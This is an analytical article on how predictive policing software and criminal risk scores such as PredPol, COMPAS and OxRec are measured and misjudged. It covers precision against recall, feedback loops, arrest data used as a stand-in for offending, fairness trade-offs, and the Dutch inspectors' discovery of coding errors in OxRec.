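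Predictive policing companies have tended to compare crime with the year before. *Evaluation of the MPS Predictive Policing Trial* (Bryant, Azhar and colleagues, 2015), a university study of a trial by London's Metropolitan Police, quotes PredPol's claims of a 21% drop in violent crime and a 50% drop in residential burglaries from the same period a year earlier. This comparison cannot separate the software's effect from that of anything else that changed in the meantime. The study adds that the companies rarely discuss whether patrols might increase recorded crime by detecting more of it. The companies had supplied three products to the London trial for free, under non-disclosure agreements. The university team therefore blacked out any passage that might identify a product, so a police force reading the public version cannot learn how a particular vendor performed.

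Kent Police's chief constable reported a 6% fall in street violence during a pilot of PredPol (Police Professional's *Predictive technology gives Kent Police visible presence in community policing*). The force later dropped the product. One of its superintendents said that PredPol had a good record of predicting where crime was likely, but that it was "more challenging" to show it had reduced crime (BBC's *Kent Police stop using crime predicting software*).

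A police force can avoid the problem by choosing some forecast boxes at random to leave unpatrolled and comparing them with the rest. This takes a lot of data, because most small boxes have no crime on most days. Ratcliffe (2020) reports a randomised trial in Philadelphia that found less property crime in forecast areas patrolled by marked cars, but the small size of the areas made it hard to reach statistical power.

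### Plainfield: five answers from one set of forecasts

To score PredPol's forecasts, The Markup asked 38 police departments for records of which boxes their officers had visited. Only Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people, supplied enough records. Its police had paid $20,500 for the first year and, according to a captain, used the system rarely "if at all". The Markup could therefore check the forecasts against what happened when officers mostly stayed away from the boxes.

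PredPol made 23,760 forecasts for Plainfield between 25 February and 18 December 2018, about 80 a day. Each forecast was for one type of crime in a box on the map, about 500 feet on a side, during a police shift of just under 12 hours. The Markup removed the 129 forecasts whose boxes an officer had visited, which left 23,631. It enlarged the boxes to 600 feet on a side to allow for imprecise addresses, and counted a forecast as correct if someone reported a crime of the predicted type in the box during the shift.

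| Question | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How often did a forecast of robbery or aggravated assault come true? | 32 of 5,722 forecasts | 0.6% |
| How often did a burglary forecast come true? | 8 burglaries, 10,141 forecasts | 0.1% |
| How often did any forecast come true? | fewer than 100 of 23,631 | under 0.5% |
| How often was there a report of any crime at all in the box? | about 4,250 of 23,631 | 18% |
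| What share of the relevant crimes had a matching forecast? | 34 of 336 crimes | 10% |

The first three rows measure precision, which matters to an officer deciding whether to drive to a box. The fourth loosens the definition of a hit so much that a fraud report counts as a hit for a burglary forecast. Plainfield recorded only 3,066 usable crime reports in the period, so many of them must have counted for several overlapping forecasts. The last row measures recall, which matters to a resident who wants to know how much crime the system could help prevent.

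A company could truthfully advertise the 18%, and a critic could truthfully cite the 0.1%. In its summary of *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes*, The Markup wrote that the algorithm was "right less than 1% of the time". That is correct, but no forecaster could have done much better with so many boxes. Plainfield had about one relevant crime and 80 forecasts a day. If each crime matched one box, a perfect forecaster would have been right 1.4% of the time overall and 2.4% of the time for robbery and assault.

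Plainfield's results were fairly similar to those in the founders' own trials. The software predicted 10% of relevant crimes in Plainfield, compared with 4.7% to 9.8% in the trials, and its precision in Los Angeles was similarly low, at about one crime per 100 boxes. The founders published recall and The Markup led with precision, so similar performance looked like a success in the founders' account and a failure in The Markup's.

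Neither number means much without a baseline. The Markup judged the software slightly better than "blindly throwing darts at a map", but it did not publish a score for random guessing, which can be roughly estimated. The company issued about 19 robbery and assault forecasts a day, each lasting a little under half the day, so about nine were active at any moment. Even at 600 feet on a side, nine boxes cover only about 2% of Plainfield's six square miles. Random guesses would have matched about 3 of the 139 robberies and assaults, while the software's forecasts matched 20. For burglary, the same calculation gives 4 matches by chance, compared with the software's 8.

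Beating randomly placed boxes is easy, though, because crime clusters. The Markup cites research from Seattle that found half of all reported incidents over 14 years took place on 4.5% of the blocks. A fair test would compare PredPol's boxes with the same number of boxes, of the same size and for the same shifts, placed by counting the past year's crimes or by asking local officers. Ana Lalley, the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, a former PredPol customer, wrote that many of her department's officers believed they could make similar predictions from experience.

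In Plainfield, officers happened to visit 44 boxes flagged for robbery or assault and 37 flagged for burglary, and nobody reported a matching crime in any of them. A vendor could present this as 81 patrols and no crimes, which would be misleading because, at the rates in unpatrolled boxes, one would expect only about 0.3 crimes in those 81 even if no officer had gone.

On the company's website, a Plainfield sergeant praised PredPol, describing a robbery ten feet from a location it had predicted and saying he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the prediction boxes. The captain told The Markup that he did not know of the robbery. Geolitica did not respond to the findings.

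### Feedback loops

Police records are an incomplete measure of crime, and a forecast can change the records used to grade it if the patrols it directs produce new ones. In 2016 Kristian Lum, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, and William Isaac fed Oakland's 2010 drug-crime records into PredPol's published algorithm (Science News, *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*). Those records showed about 200 times more drug arrests in West Oakland and around International Boulevard than elsewhere (Oakland North, *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland*). Lum and Isaac used a national health survey to get an independent estimate of who used drugs.

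According to a summary by the American Mathematical Society, the simulated patrols would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. When Lum and Isaac assumed that patrols led to extra arrests, a feedback effect appeared. They needed the health survey to see the error, because the forecasts agreed with the police records used to make them.

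Ensign and colleagues explain the mechanism with an urn. One officer covers two districts, and the urn holds a red ball for each past crime recorded in district A and a black ball for each one in district B. Every morning the officer draws a ball, patrols the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of days in A and 11% of days in B. An accurate system would send about 52% of patrols to B. But B gains balls both because it has slightly more crime and because the officer visits it more often as its balls accumulate. When B holds 60% of the balls, it receives about 62% of the new ones, so its share tends to rise. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all the patrols. If the two districts have the same crime rate, the final split is random and depends on how many balls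 of each colour the urn started with, so an old imbalance in the records can persist indefinitely.

PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, defended the company in Mic's article *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. He said PredPol did not forecast drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively. Police usually learn of burglaries and car thefts when victims call, whether or not an officer is nearby.

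The urn model supports much of this reply. Ensign and colleagues extend it to include crimes that residents report from both districts every day. With equal weight on residents' reports and officers' discoveries, their formula gives district B about 54% of patrols in the example above, instead of 100%. The correct figure is 52%, so including residents' reports removes most of the runaway effect. But when they ran a version of PredPol's model on simulated Oakland data, it still seemed prone to feedback even with many residents' reports. They also assume, generously, that residents in both districts report crime at the same rate. The Markup cites federal figures showing that victims report fewer than half of violent and property crimes, and that Black, Latino and poorer victims are more likely to report them than white and richer victims.

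A simple correction exists for records shaped by where officers patrol. If officers spend 90% of their time in one of two districts, the system should discard 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. This requires knowing whether the police or the public first noticed each crime, which Plainfield's records did not show. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum noted that the Oakland data were themselves a version of the police department's crime reports. The term "crime report" therefore does not establish that a victim reported the crime.

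There is less direct evidence of a feedback loop in real cities. The Markup compared forecasts with arrests in 11 departments and found that arrest rates in the boxes were the same whether or not the software had forecast a crime there that day. According to The Markup (2021), PredPol's founders found that people of colour made up about the same share of arrests in Los Angeles under the software as under human analysts. They again used existing practice as the baseline, so the result cannot show whether that practice was fair.

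### Who sets the measure in Britain

In February 2025, Amnesty International UK's *UK police forces supercharging racism crime predicting tech* counted 32 British forces that had used geographic crime prediction or related tools. Central government has since taken a larger role. In April 2026 the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, announced that it had given 27 forces a map of knife-crime hotspots, precise to a tenth of a square kilometre, and £26 million for patrols, cameras and knife detectors in those places (*Knife crime hotspots to see surge in police operations*). To get the money, a force must agree its target areas with the Home Office, according to Police Professional's *Forces to be given mapping technology to tackle knife crime hotspots* (2026). The map shows where knife crime has concentrated, so it is close to the simple baseline that PredPol should have had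 to beat.

A more ambitious map that uses AI is due by 2030. The public research funder UKRI is paying for it and works with the Home Office on the programme. UKRI's *Safer Streets mission* sets the goal as a "30% reduction in crime metrics" for offences targeted by "well implemented pilots". The target doesn't specify the metrics or the comparison areas, and a pilot that misses it could be excluded afterwards as poorly implemented. The lack of a comparison matters because officials choose hotspots for their bad figures, and a street picked after an unusually violent year will tend to be calmer the next year, with or without extra police.

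The same problem affects an existing programme. Knife-enabled robbery rose 9% in the year to June 2024, and in October 2024 ministers launched a taskforce with seven police forces to reduce it. The Home Office collects the robbery figures from the police, and its releases measure progress from the year of the 9% rise. In *John Wilkins to Ed Humpherson regularising knife crime statistics*, Wilkins, the Home Office's chief statistician, told the statistics regulator that the department would replace its occasional releases with quarterly ones from May 2026. A fixed schedule is a safeguard because it stops a department from publishing only when the numbers look good. Wilkins also called the change "a positive news story for our department" and moved the first release to one minute past midnight to fit the department's publicity plans.

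Robbery is a reasonable choice of label, because most victims who report it do so without an officer having to find the crime. Knife possession is a less reasonable one, because more searches will usually find more knives, and HM Government's *Protecting Lives, Building Hope* (2026) says the new maps help forces to target stop and search. A minister could present a rise in seizures as good policing and a fall as fewer people carrying knives. In UKRI's announcement *£50m research and innovation programme launched to make Britain's streets safer*, the policing minister, Sarah Jones, listed the growing number of weapons taken out of circulation as progress, alongside falls in knife homicides and hospital admissions. Hospital admissions are the most useful of these figures for judging patrols, because hospital staff record them and the number of searches does not directly affect the count.

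The College of Policing, which sets standards for forces in England and Wales, is examining about 100 AI tools already in use, including some for predictive policing. Its chief executive, Andy Marsh, promised "rigorous evaluation" in an interview quoted in Wilding and Burgess's *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted*. Marsh previously led Avon and Somerset Police, which built at least 23 predictive models and scored their performance itself. The two reporters gave an outside auditor the scores for 13 of them, and the auditor found that most had low precision. The force said it had never deployed some of the models and was now looking for an independent party to review them. *Demand Limits on Police AI*, a campaign by the civil-liberties group Liberty, calls for compulsory independent testing before police use any AI system on the public.

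## COMPAS: reoffending measured by arrests

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a program that estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime. American courts use it to help decide whom to keep in jail. *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the non-profit American newsroom ProPublica, concluded that the program was biased against Black defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that it was fair to Black and white defendants. The two sides disagreed about which errors matter, but both measured reoffending by new arrests because neither could observe who had actually committed a crime. Police records were therefore again used as ground truth, this time for predictions about people rather than places.

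### From a questionnaire to a courtroom

Most people booked into jail in Broward County, Florida, answer a COMPAS questionnaire. The software uses the answers to score three risks from 1 to 10: reoffending, violent reoffending and missing court. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high, according to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

Northpointe keeps the formula secret, and outsiders have made mistakes about it. A 2018 journal article described the score as using 137 inputs. The company, by then trading as equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items record a person's needs and play no part in the risk score. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* describes an attempt to infer parts of the formula from public data. The results contradicted some of ProPublica's claims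 about what the formula contains and suggested that many scores may be miscalculated.

Broward County uses the score mainly to decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Elsewhere, judges and parole boards consult such scores when deciding bond, sentences or parole. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, notes that laws in Pennsylvania and Virginia permit risk tools in sentencing as long as the sentence stays within the guidelines. A false positive can therefore keep a harmless person in jail, and a false negative can free someone who then hurts somebody.

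ProPublica cites a 2013 review by Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh of 19 American risk tools. For most of the tools, they found only one or two American studies of validity, and the tools' developers had often done those studies themselves.

### ProPublica and Northpointe

ProPublica used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. It kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial and looked them up in court records by name and date of birth. (In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong.)

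ProPublica used Northpointe's definition of reoffending. In a 2009 study, the company had defined recidivism as "a finger-printable arrest involving a charge and a filing". ProPublica interpreted this as a new crime that led to a jail booking, and left out traffic tickets, arrests for missing court dates, and charges for crimes committed before the score. It also took its two-year window from Northpointe, whose guide for practitioners describes the score as a prediction of a new offence within that time. ProPublica grouped medium and high scores as "higher risk" because the same guide says supervision agencies are more interested in both than in low scores.

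| | Higher risk, rearrested | Higher risk, no new arrest | Low risk, rearrested | Low risk, no new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 1,369 | 805 | 532 | 990 |
| White defendants | 505 | 349 | 461 | 1,139 |

ProPublica found that, among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (45%) as higher risk, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23%). The opposite error was more common among white defendants. COMPAS had rated 48% of white defendants with a new arrest as low risk, compared with 28% of Black defendants with a new arrest.

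Northpointe answered with a 37-page critique that focused on the defendants COMPAS had rated higher risk. By ProPublica's counts, 805 of the 2,174 Black defendants in that group (37%) and 349 of the 854 white defendants (41%) had no new arrest. Precision, the share who were arrested again, was therefore 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. A judge could interpret a higher-risk rating in about the same way whatever the defendant's race.

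Both calculations use the same 805 and 349 false positives. ProPublica divided them by the number of defendants who were not rearrested, and Northpointe divided them by the number COMPAS had flagged.

Northpointe also complained that pooling medium and high scores inflated the false positives. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* reports that the racial gap widened when only high scores were counted, with Black defendants who had no new arrest three times as likely as their white counterparts to be rated high-risk. Chouldechova confirms that the imbalance persists at the higher cutoff.

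The same response wrongly states that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. In ProPublica's table, 59% of white defendants with higher scores had a new arrest, compared with 63% of Black defendants with higher scores. ProPublica drew the claim from likelihood ratios, which measure how much a higher score changes the odds of rearrest. A higher score multiplies those odds by 2.23 for white defendants and by 1.61 for Black defendants. It is therefore more informative about white defendants, but they start from lower odds and still end up slightly less likely to have a new arrest.

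ProPublica also misapplied the two-year window. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica dropped people with less than two years of follow-up if they had no new arrest, but kept them if they did. This raised the rearrest rate in the file from about 36% to about 45%. The error inflates precision, the measure Northpointe preferred. It has little effect on ProPublica's false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people who had the same outcome.

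### Why both could be right

Chouldechova showed that the two complaints follow from a single equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, PPV is precision, and p is the base rate, meaning the share of the group with a new arrest. Out of N people, pN have a new arrest, and the score correctly flags a fraction 1 − FNR of them. Multiplying the number of correct flags by (1 − PPV)/PPV, the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones, gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people without a new arrest gives the false positive rate.

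In ProPublica's data the base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, and the equation reproduces the disputed figures:

- Black defendants: 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 = 45%
- White defendants: 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 = 23%

Even if precision and the false negative rate had been identical for both races, the difference in base rates alone would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Northpointe could not have fixed this with a better questionnaire unless it predicted perfectly. When base rates differ, an imperfect score with equal precision must have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both.

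A developer can choose which measure to equalise, but each choice has drawbacks. Chouldechova calculates that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants, while keeping precision equal, would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who are later arrested again, up from 28%. In at least some cases, Chouldechova prefers to accept unequal precision, for example by using a different cutoff for each group. Different cutoffs would mean treating some people with the same score differently because of their race.

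If a higher-risk rating always meant twelve months in jail and a low rating meant none, then at the error rates above, people with no new arrest would serve an average of 5.4 months if they were Black and 2.8 months if they were white. Northpointe's measure would not detect this disparity. ProPublica's measure can also miss a disparity, because even with equal error rates, the same score could indicate a different chance of rearrest for Black and white defendants. Arithmetic cannot settle which disparity matters more, and a company that sells the score has an obvious reason to prefer the measure by which its score looks fair.

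### A perfect score for the wrong outcome

The 51% and 39% in the equation are rates of rearrest, and many offenders are never caught. Chouldechova raises this as a key limitation, citing FBI figures that show police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, an audit that uses arrests can mislead.

Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and 400 in each group commit one new offence. Police arrest half of the offenders in group A and a quarter of those in group B, and they never arrest an innocent person. A developer builds a score that predicts rearrest perfectly.

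| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 400 (40%) | 400 (40%) |
| People with a new arrest, all flagged by the score | 200 (20%) | 100 (10%) |
| Errors when arrest is the label | 0 | 0 |
| Reoffenders the score misses | 200 of 400 (50%) | 300 of 400 (75%) |
| Reoffenders among those rated low risk | 200 of 800 (25%) | 300 of 900 (33%) |

The score rates group A as twice as risky, although the two groups behave identically. An auditor who checked it against the arrest records would find no fault by either ProPublica's measure or Northpointe's, because the score predicts arrests perfectly, which is the one case in which both measures can be satisfied. Only someone with a separate source of information about offending could detect the problem.

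A twofold difference in estimated risk can lead to a larger difference in who is jailed. A less capable tool that used only group membership would estimate a 20% risk for everyone in group A and 10% for everyone in group B. A judge who jailed anyone above 15% would then jail all of group A and none of group B.

*Requirement 1*, from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that studies responsible AI, argues that most of these tools exist to estimate danger to the public, so a developer cannot defend a score by saying it was only meant to predict arrest. Records of bank robbery are close to complete, because banks report nearly every robbery and police take every report seriously. Arrests are a much poorer measure of marijuana possession, for which Black Americans are much more likely than white Americans to be arrested despite similar rates of use. A label of "any arrest" puts both offences in one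 category. The Baker Institute's *Predicting Arrests, but Little Else* points out that a person can have a high risk of arrest without being a high risk to public safety.

### Arrests for violent crime

Some researchers therefore test risk scores only against arrests for violent crime, where police have less discretion. Victim surveys support this approach, since the racial make-up of violent offenders as victims describe them roughly matches that of people arrested. Several earlier studies also found that police were less likely to arrest Black violent offenders than white ones.

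Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, each recorded as either Black or white. The researchers calculated how often these incidents led to an arrest.

| Offence | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
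|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Forcible rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

For robbery and assault, arrest rates were higher for white offenders than for Black offenders, the opposite of what critics of COMPAS might expect. Geography explains much of the difference. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates, but Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with a Black offender and only 5% of those with a white one. Statewide, the arrest rate was 20 points higher for white offenders.

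Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for low arrest rates in places like Memphis. Police may put less effort into the less serious violent crimes when the victims are Black, or residents with a history of bad treatment may be less willing to help the police. Differences in how police forces record crimes could also contribute. In each case, a score trained on Tennessee's arrests would tend to underestimate how often people in Memphis reoffend. It would also underestimate the risk from sex offenders, since only about a quarter of recorded rapes led to an arrest.

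These figures do not establish that arrest data favour Black defendants in general. They cover only crimes known to police, and victims reported about two in five violent crimes in 2019. The records also count most Hispanic people as white. When the researchers adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the estimated effect of the offender's race changed size, and sometimes direction, depending on which incidents they included, so they decline to give a single figure for it.

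Drug offences and drunk driving seem to have the opposite bias. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, used a national survey of self-reported offences and found that Black and Hispanic men were more likely than white men to be arrested for such offences. They then tried to estimate how this affects risk scores by calculating four scores now in use, none of them COMPAS, from the arrest records of 10,000 people in Harris County, Texas. Among people of the same age group and sex with similar arrest records, Black people scored 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher than white people.

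Next they estimated the offences missing from the records. Dividing a group's arrests by its arrest rate gives its total offences, so 10 arrests at a rate of 5% imply 200 offences, 190 of them unrecorded. The researchers distributed some of the unrecorded offences among the people in the sample and matched them again, this time on estimated offending. The gap grew to between 4.5 and 11 points. This is a rough estimate that depends on the surveys and on how the researchers distributed the missing offences, but it is one of the few available. Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024) reviewed the field in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment* and found that most tests for bias in effect treat arrests as an unbiased measure of offending, and that little research had tried to measure how much bias this introduces.

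COMPAS's main score counts drug arrests and assault arrests alike. If the bias runs in one direction for drugs and the opposite direction for assault, the direction of the overall bias depends on the mix of offences and on local police practices. ProPublica's data cannot show which direction that is.

### When more data makes a score worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that extra information can make a prediction worse when the label is a proxy, although a developer would normally expect it to help or, at worst, make no difference.

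Their main example is a defendant's neighbourhood. Suppose two men have four past arrests each. One lives where police make an arrest for half of all offences, so he has probably committed about 8, while the other lives where they make an arrest for a quarter, so he has probably committed about 16. Past behaviour is an imperfect guide, so suppose that in the next period each man's number of offences moves halfway towards an average of 8. The first man commits 8 offences and police arrest him 4 times, while the second commits 12 and police arrest him 3 times.

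A model that includes the neighbourhood will correctly predict more arrests for the first man. A judge who takes that as a prediction of crime will rank the two men the wrong way round. A model that used only their past arrests would rate them equally, which is also wrong but less so. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this result for models in which the extra factor has a linear effect. Leaving the factor out improves prediction of the true outcome if, among people with the same other inputs, the factor is associated with more arrests but less offending, or the reverse.

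Researchers compared two models on 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large American county. One used age and past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Since nobody had recorded true offending, the researchers simulated it under a range of assumptions. The smaller model did better if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than otherwise similar people, and the larger model did better if they were sufficiently more likely to. The researchers could not tell from the arrest data which assumption was right.

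The researchers had a firmer test in health care, where the data included a measure of patients' actual illness as well as the cost of their care. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 128 inputs and one with 150, using data built to resemble real patient records. The 128-input model identified more of the seriously ill patients, whatever the number of places in the programme. A developer that picked inputs by how accurately they predicted cost, the proxy for illness, would have chosen the 150-input model.

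The same difficulty affects the common argument that making a score fairer makes it less accurate and so endangers the public. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) reply that a score can become less accurate at predicting arrests without becoming less accurate at predicting crime. They are right, which is a good reason to distrust published estimates of how much accuracy fairer scores lose. They also conclude that making COMPAS fairer would not reduce "the type of accuracy that matters". This is harder to support because, as they acknowledge, there are no reliable data on who commits crimes. Their conclusion rests on their view that there is no evidence of significantly different offending rates between Black people and others. The robbery and assault figures from the 16 states are a reason to check the direction of the error in arrest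 data for each kind of crime before correcting it.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also argue that models such as COMPAS amplify the bias in their training data. But they treat ProPublica's file as COMPAS's training data, although ProPublica compiled it from the records of people COMPAS had already scored. Their result applies to models fitted to that file, and may or may not hold for the model Northpointe built.

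### People in jail produce no outcome

Jailing people leaves a further gap in the records, because rearrest is a selective label, observed only for those whom a court has released. Zilka and colleagues note that researchers can evaluate these tools only on that group.

Suppose a tool rates 200 defendants as high risk and a judge jails 150 of them. Of the 50 released, 20 have a new arrest, so the measured precision is 40%. Any number of the other 150 might have had a new arrest if the judge had released them, so precision for all 200 could be anywhere from 10% to 85%. The judge presumably saw something reassuring about the 50, such as a steady job, that the tool did not take into account. If judges are good at identifying defendants who are less likely to be rearrested, 40% is too low an estimate for all 200.

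Parole boards create the same gap for people they refuse to release. A board that follows the scores closely will free few people with high scores, so the next version of the tool will have few such cases to learn from. Waiting for more data then won't correct a mistake about that group.

In one analysis, ProPublica adjusted for time in custody by counting only the days each person was free, so that a month in jail did not count as a month of good behaviour. But this relies on the uncertain assumption that people in custody would have behaved like free people with the same score.

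A score can also affect the outcome for people who are released. Northpointe's guide says agencies pay more attention to people with medium and high scores, and closer attention may turn up more offences. According to the Baker Institute, some tools count violations of supervision conditions, such as a missed probation meeting or a failed drug test, as reoffending. An officer who tests a high-scoring person every week will find more failures than one who tests a low-scoring person twice a year, even if the two people take drugs equally often. Each extra failure would make the score look more accurate.

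### What could replace arrests

Unlike most of the alternatives, arrest records are often available to outsiders. ProPublica could recalculate Northpointe's error rates because the county held the scores and the courts published the charges. Nobody could do the same for ShotSpotter, because the company treats the recordings as its property. Police also usually make an arrest long before a court reaches a verdict, so a developer can test a score against recent cases.

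Convictions exclude people whom a court clears, but the police must still catch someone before a court can convict them. Convictions therefore reflect any bias in who gets arrested, and they also depend on the decisions of prosecutors, juries and judges. Partnership on AI cites evidence that wrongful convictions also occur at different rates in different racial groups.

Surveys can measure crime without relying on police records. Victims can describe an offender they saw, but not someone who burgled their empty house, and victim surveys miss crimes that have no victim, such as drug possession. Surveys that ask people about their own offences cover those crimes if people answer honestly. But according to Fogliato and colleagues, most of the detailed data come from young people in a few places, such as Philadelphia and Maricopa County, Arizona, and may not apply to older defendants elsewhere.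 Partnership on AI suggests using such surveys to reweight arrest data, but warns that this is easy to do badly and that researchers would need an agreed way to tell whether it had worked. To its knowledge, no existing tool reweighted its data this way or had an agreed way to check the result.

Catalonia's prisons use a different label. Under RisCanvi, the risk tool they have used since 2009, a person counts as reoffending only if a court sentences them to prison and they enter prison to serve that sentence within five years of release. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, explain that this label is difficult to apply. Courts are slow, so a person may finish one sentence and return to prison for a crime committed before that sentence began, which should not count. Staff have to work through complex legal rules for each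 case. The prison service does this irregularly, so RisCanvi often lacks recent training data.

Singh and Castillo turned the rules into a program. Researchers who specialise in the enforcement of sentences checked random samples of its labels and explained each mistake, and Singh and Castillo revised the program until no disagreements remained. It then reproduced the official label for every release from 2010 to 2015. They also applied it to later years, which gave them 17,542 labelled releases, 17 times as many as RisCanvi's current training set. The models they built from these releases were more accurate than the existing tool and had smaller gaps in error rates between groups.

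Nobody selling a score wrote this label definition, and anyone with the rules and the court files could check how the program applied it. But it takes five years to learn the outcome of a release, and a return to prison still depends on the police and the courts. In the Catalan data, 42% of foreigners and 37% of nationals returned. It is impossible to tell from the records how much of that difference reflects what people did and how much reflects whom the police caught and the courts sent back to prison.

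## OxRec and PATTERN: risk scores that governments check themselves

Some governments use risk scores that come from a university or from their own researchers, so no vendor has to defend a product. The agency that uses such a score usually decides whether and how to test it. It can check the score against its specification, to see whether the software calculates what its designers intended, or against outcomes, to see who went on to reoffend. A score can pass either check and fail the other. Dutch inspectors checked OxRec against its specification, and the US Department of Justice checks PATTERN against outcomes every year.

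### OxRec's three software errors

OxRec (the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool) estimates a person's chance of committing any new offence and of committing a violent one. Dutch probation officers, who advise prosecutors and judges, ran it more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. To use it, they answer 13 questions on topics such as age, past violence, drug use and income. For offences of any kind, a two-year chance below 30% counts as low, 30% to 50% as medium, and anything higher as high.

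In February 2026 the Dutch justice inspectorate published its findings on the tool, Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"). The inspectors had read the probation service's code and found three errors that dated from the launch in 2018:

- The software applied the formula for prisoners to people who were not in prison, and the other way round. Prisoners' scores came out too low and everyone else's too high.
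- It treated prisoners who had served less than six months as if they had not been in prison. For this group, the two errors cancelled out.
- For general reoffending, it gave drug misuse a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571, which made drug users look less risky.

The service had also left out two of the original questions. It dropped migration background because the Dutch constitution forbids treating people differently by ethnicity. It then gave everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, the share of the Swedish prisoners in Oxford's development data who had one, instead of refitting the tool without that question. The other omitted question was about severe mental illness. The software treated everyone as not having one, so it underestimated the risk for people with psychosis.

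To measure the combined effect, the inspectors generated every possible set of answers, more than 2.9 million in all. They scored each set twice, once as the designers intended and once as the probation service's software did.

| | Intended category | Category too low | Category too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reoffending | 78.8% | 14.4% | 6.7% |
| Violent reoffending | 94.2% | 4.2% | 1.7% |

The percentages were wrong every time, even when the category did not change. The simulation gave every set of answers equal weight, however rare, so the share of real people in the wrong category could be higher or lower than 21%. DutchNews.nl (2026) reported that the system "gets it wrong 20% of the time", which the simulation did not measure.

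Here too, "wrong" means only that a score differs from the design. Suppose the design gives a man a 52% chance of reoffending, which is high, and the faulty software gives him 47%, which is medium. The inspectors counted such differences as errors without checking how many of these men reoffended, so the true figure could be closer to 47%. The design may itself be inaccurate, because its weights come from 37,100 Swedish prisoners held between 2001 and 2009, while the Dutch service also uses the tool on suspects whom no court has convicted. The two countries also define 11 of the 13 questions differently. In Sweden, for example, having a job meant at least four hours of paid work a month, but Dutch officers also count volunteering and looking after children.

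The inspectors' intended version included migration background, which the service had left out for a good reason. Some of the 21% comes from that omission, so correcting the code would reduce the figure but not to zero. The government's letter to parliament, Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), attributes the whole 21% to errors in the software.

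### Why nobody noticed for seven years

Before the launch, the service had arranged one test of OxRec against actual reoffending. OxRec's developers applied the tool to 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. They measured how well it ranked people using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. OxRec's AUC was 0.68, down from 0.75 in Sweden. The tool also greatly overestimated how many of them would reoffend, so the developers scaled everyone's predicted risk down to match the actual rate.

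That test covered the developers' formulas, but the errors were in the software the service used afterwards. The formulas were public, so someone could have found the swap by working out a few invented cases by hand and comparing the results with the software's. The inspectors found that the software had been tested too little to catch it. None of the three organisations that share Dutch probation work had overall responsibility for the algorithms, and there was no consistent policy for retesting them.

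A later check against outcomes could also have exposed the swap, but only if it tested calibration, which is whether about 40 in 100 people with a 40% score reoffend. If the two formulas differ mainly in how high they set the risk, swapping them leaves prisoners ranked in almost the same order. The AUC, which depends only on that order, would then look normal even though all the percentages were too low.

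Probation officers were badly placed to notice because they often never learn whether someone reoffended. The service partly intended the algorithm to give them feedback. A training podcast told them that their own judgement without OxRec was as reliable as tossing a coin. It also suggested that an officer who disagreed with the tool might change their verdict if the score was a point or two from the next category. The software displayed the OxRec result immediately before officers gave their final assessment.

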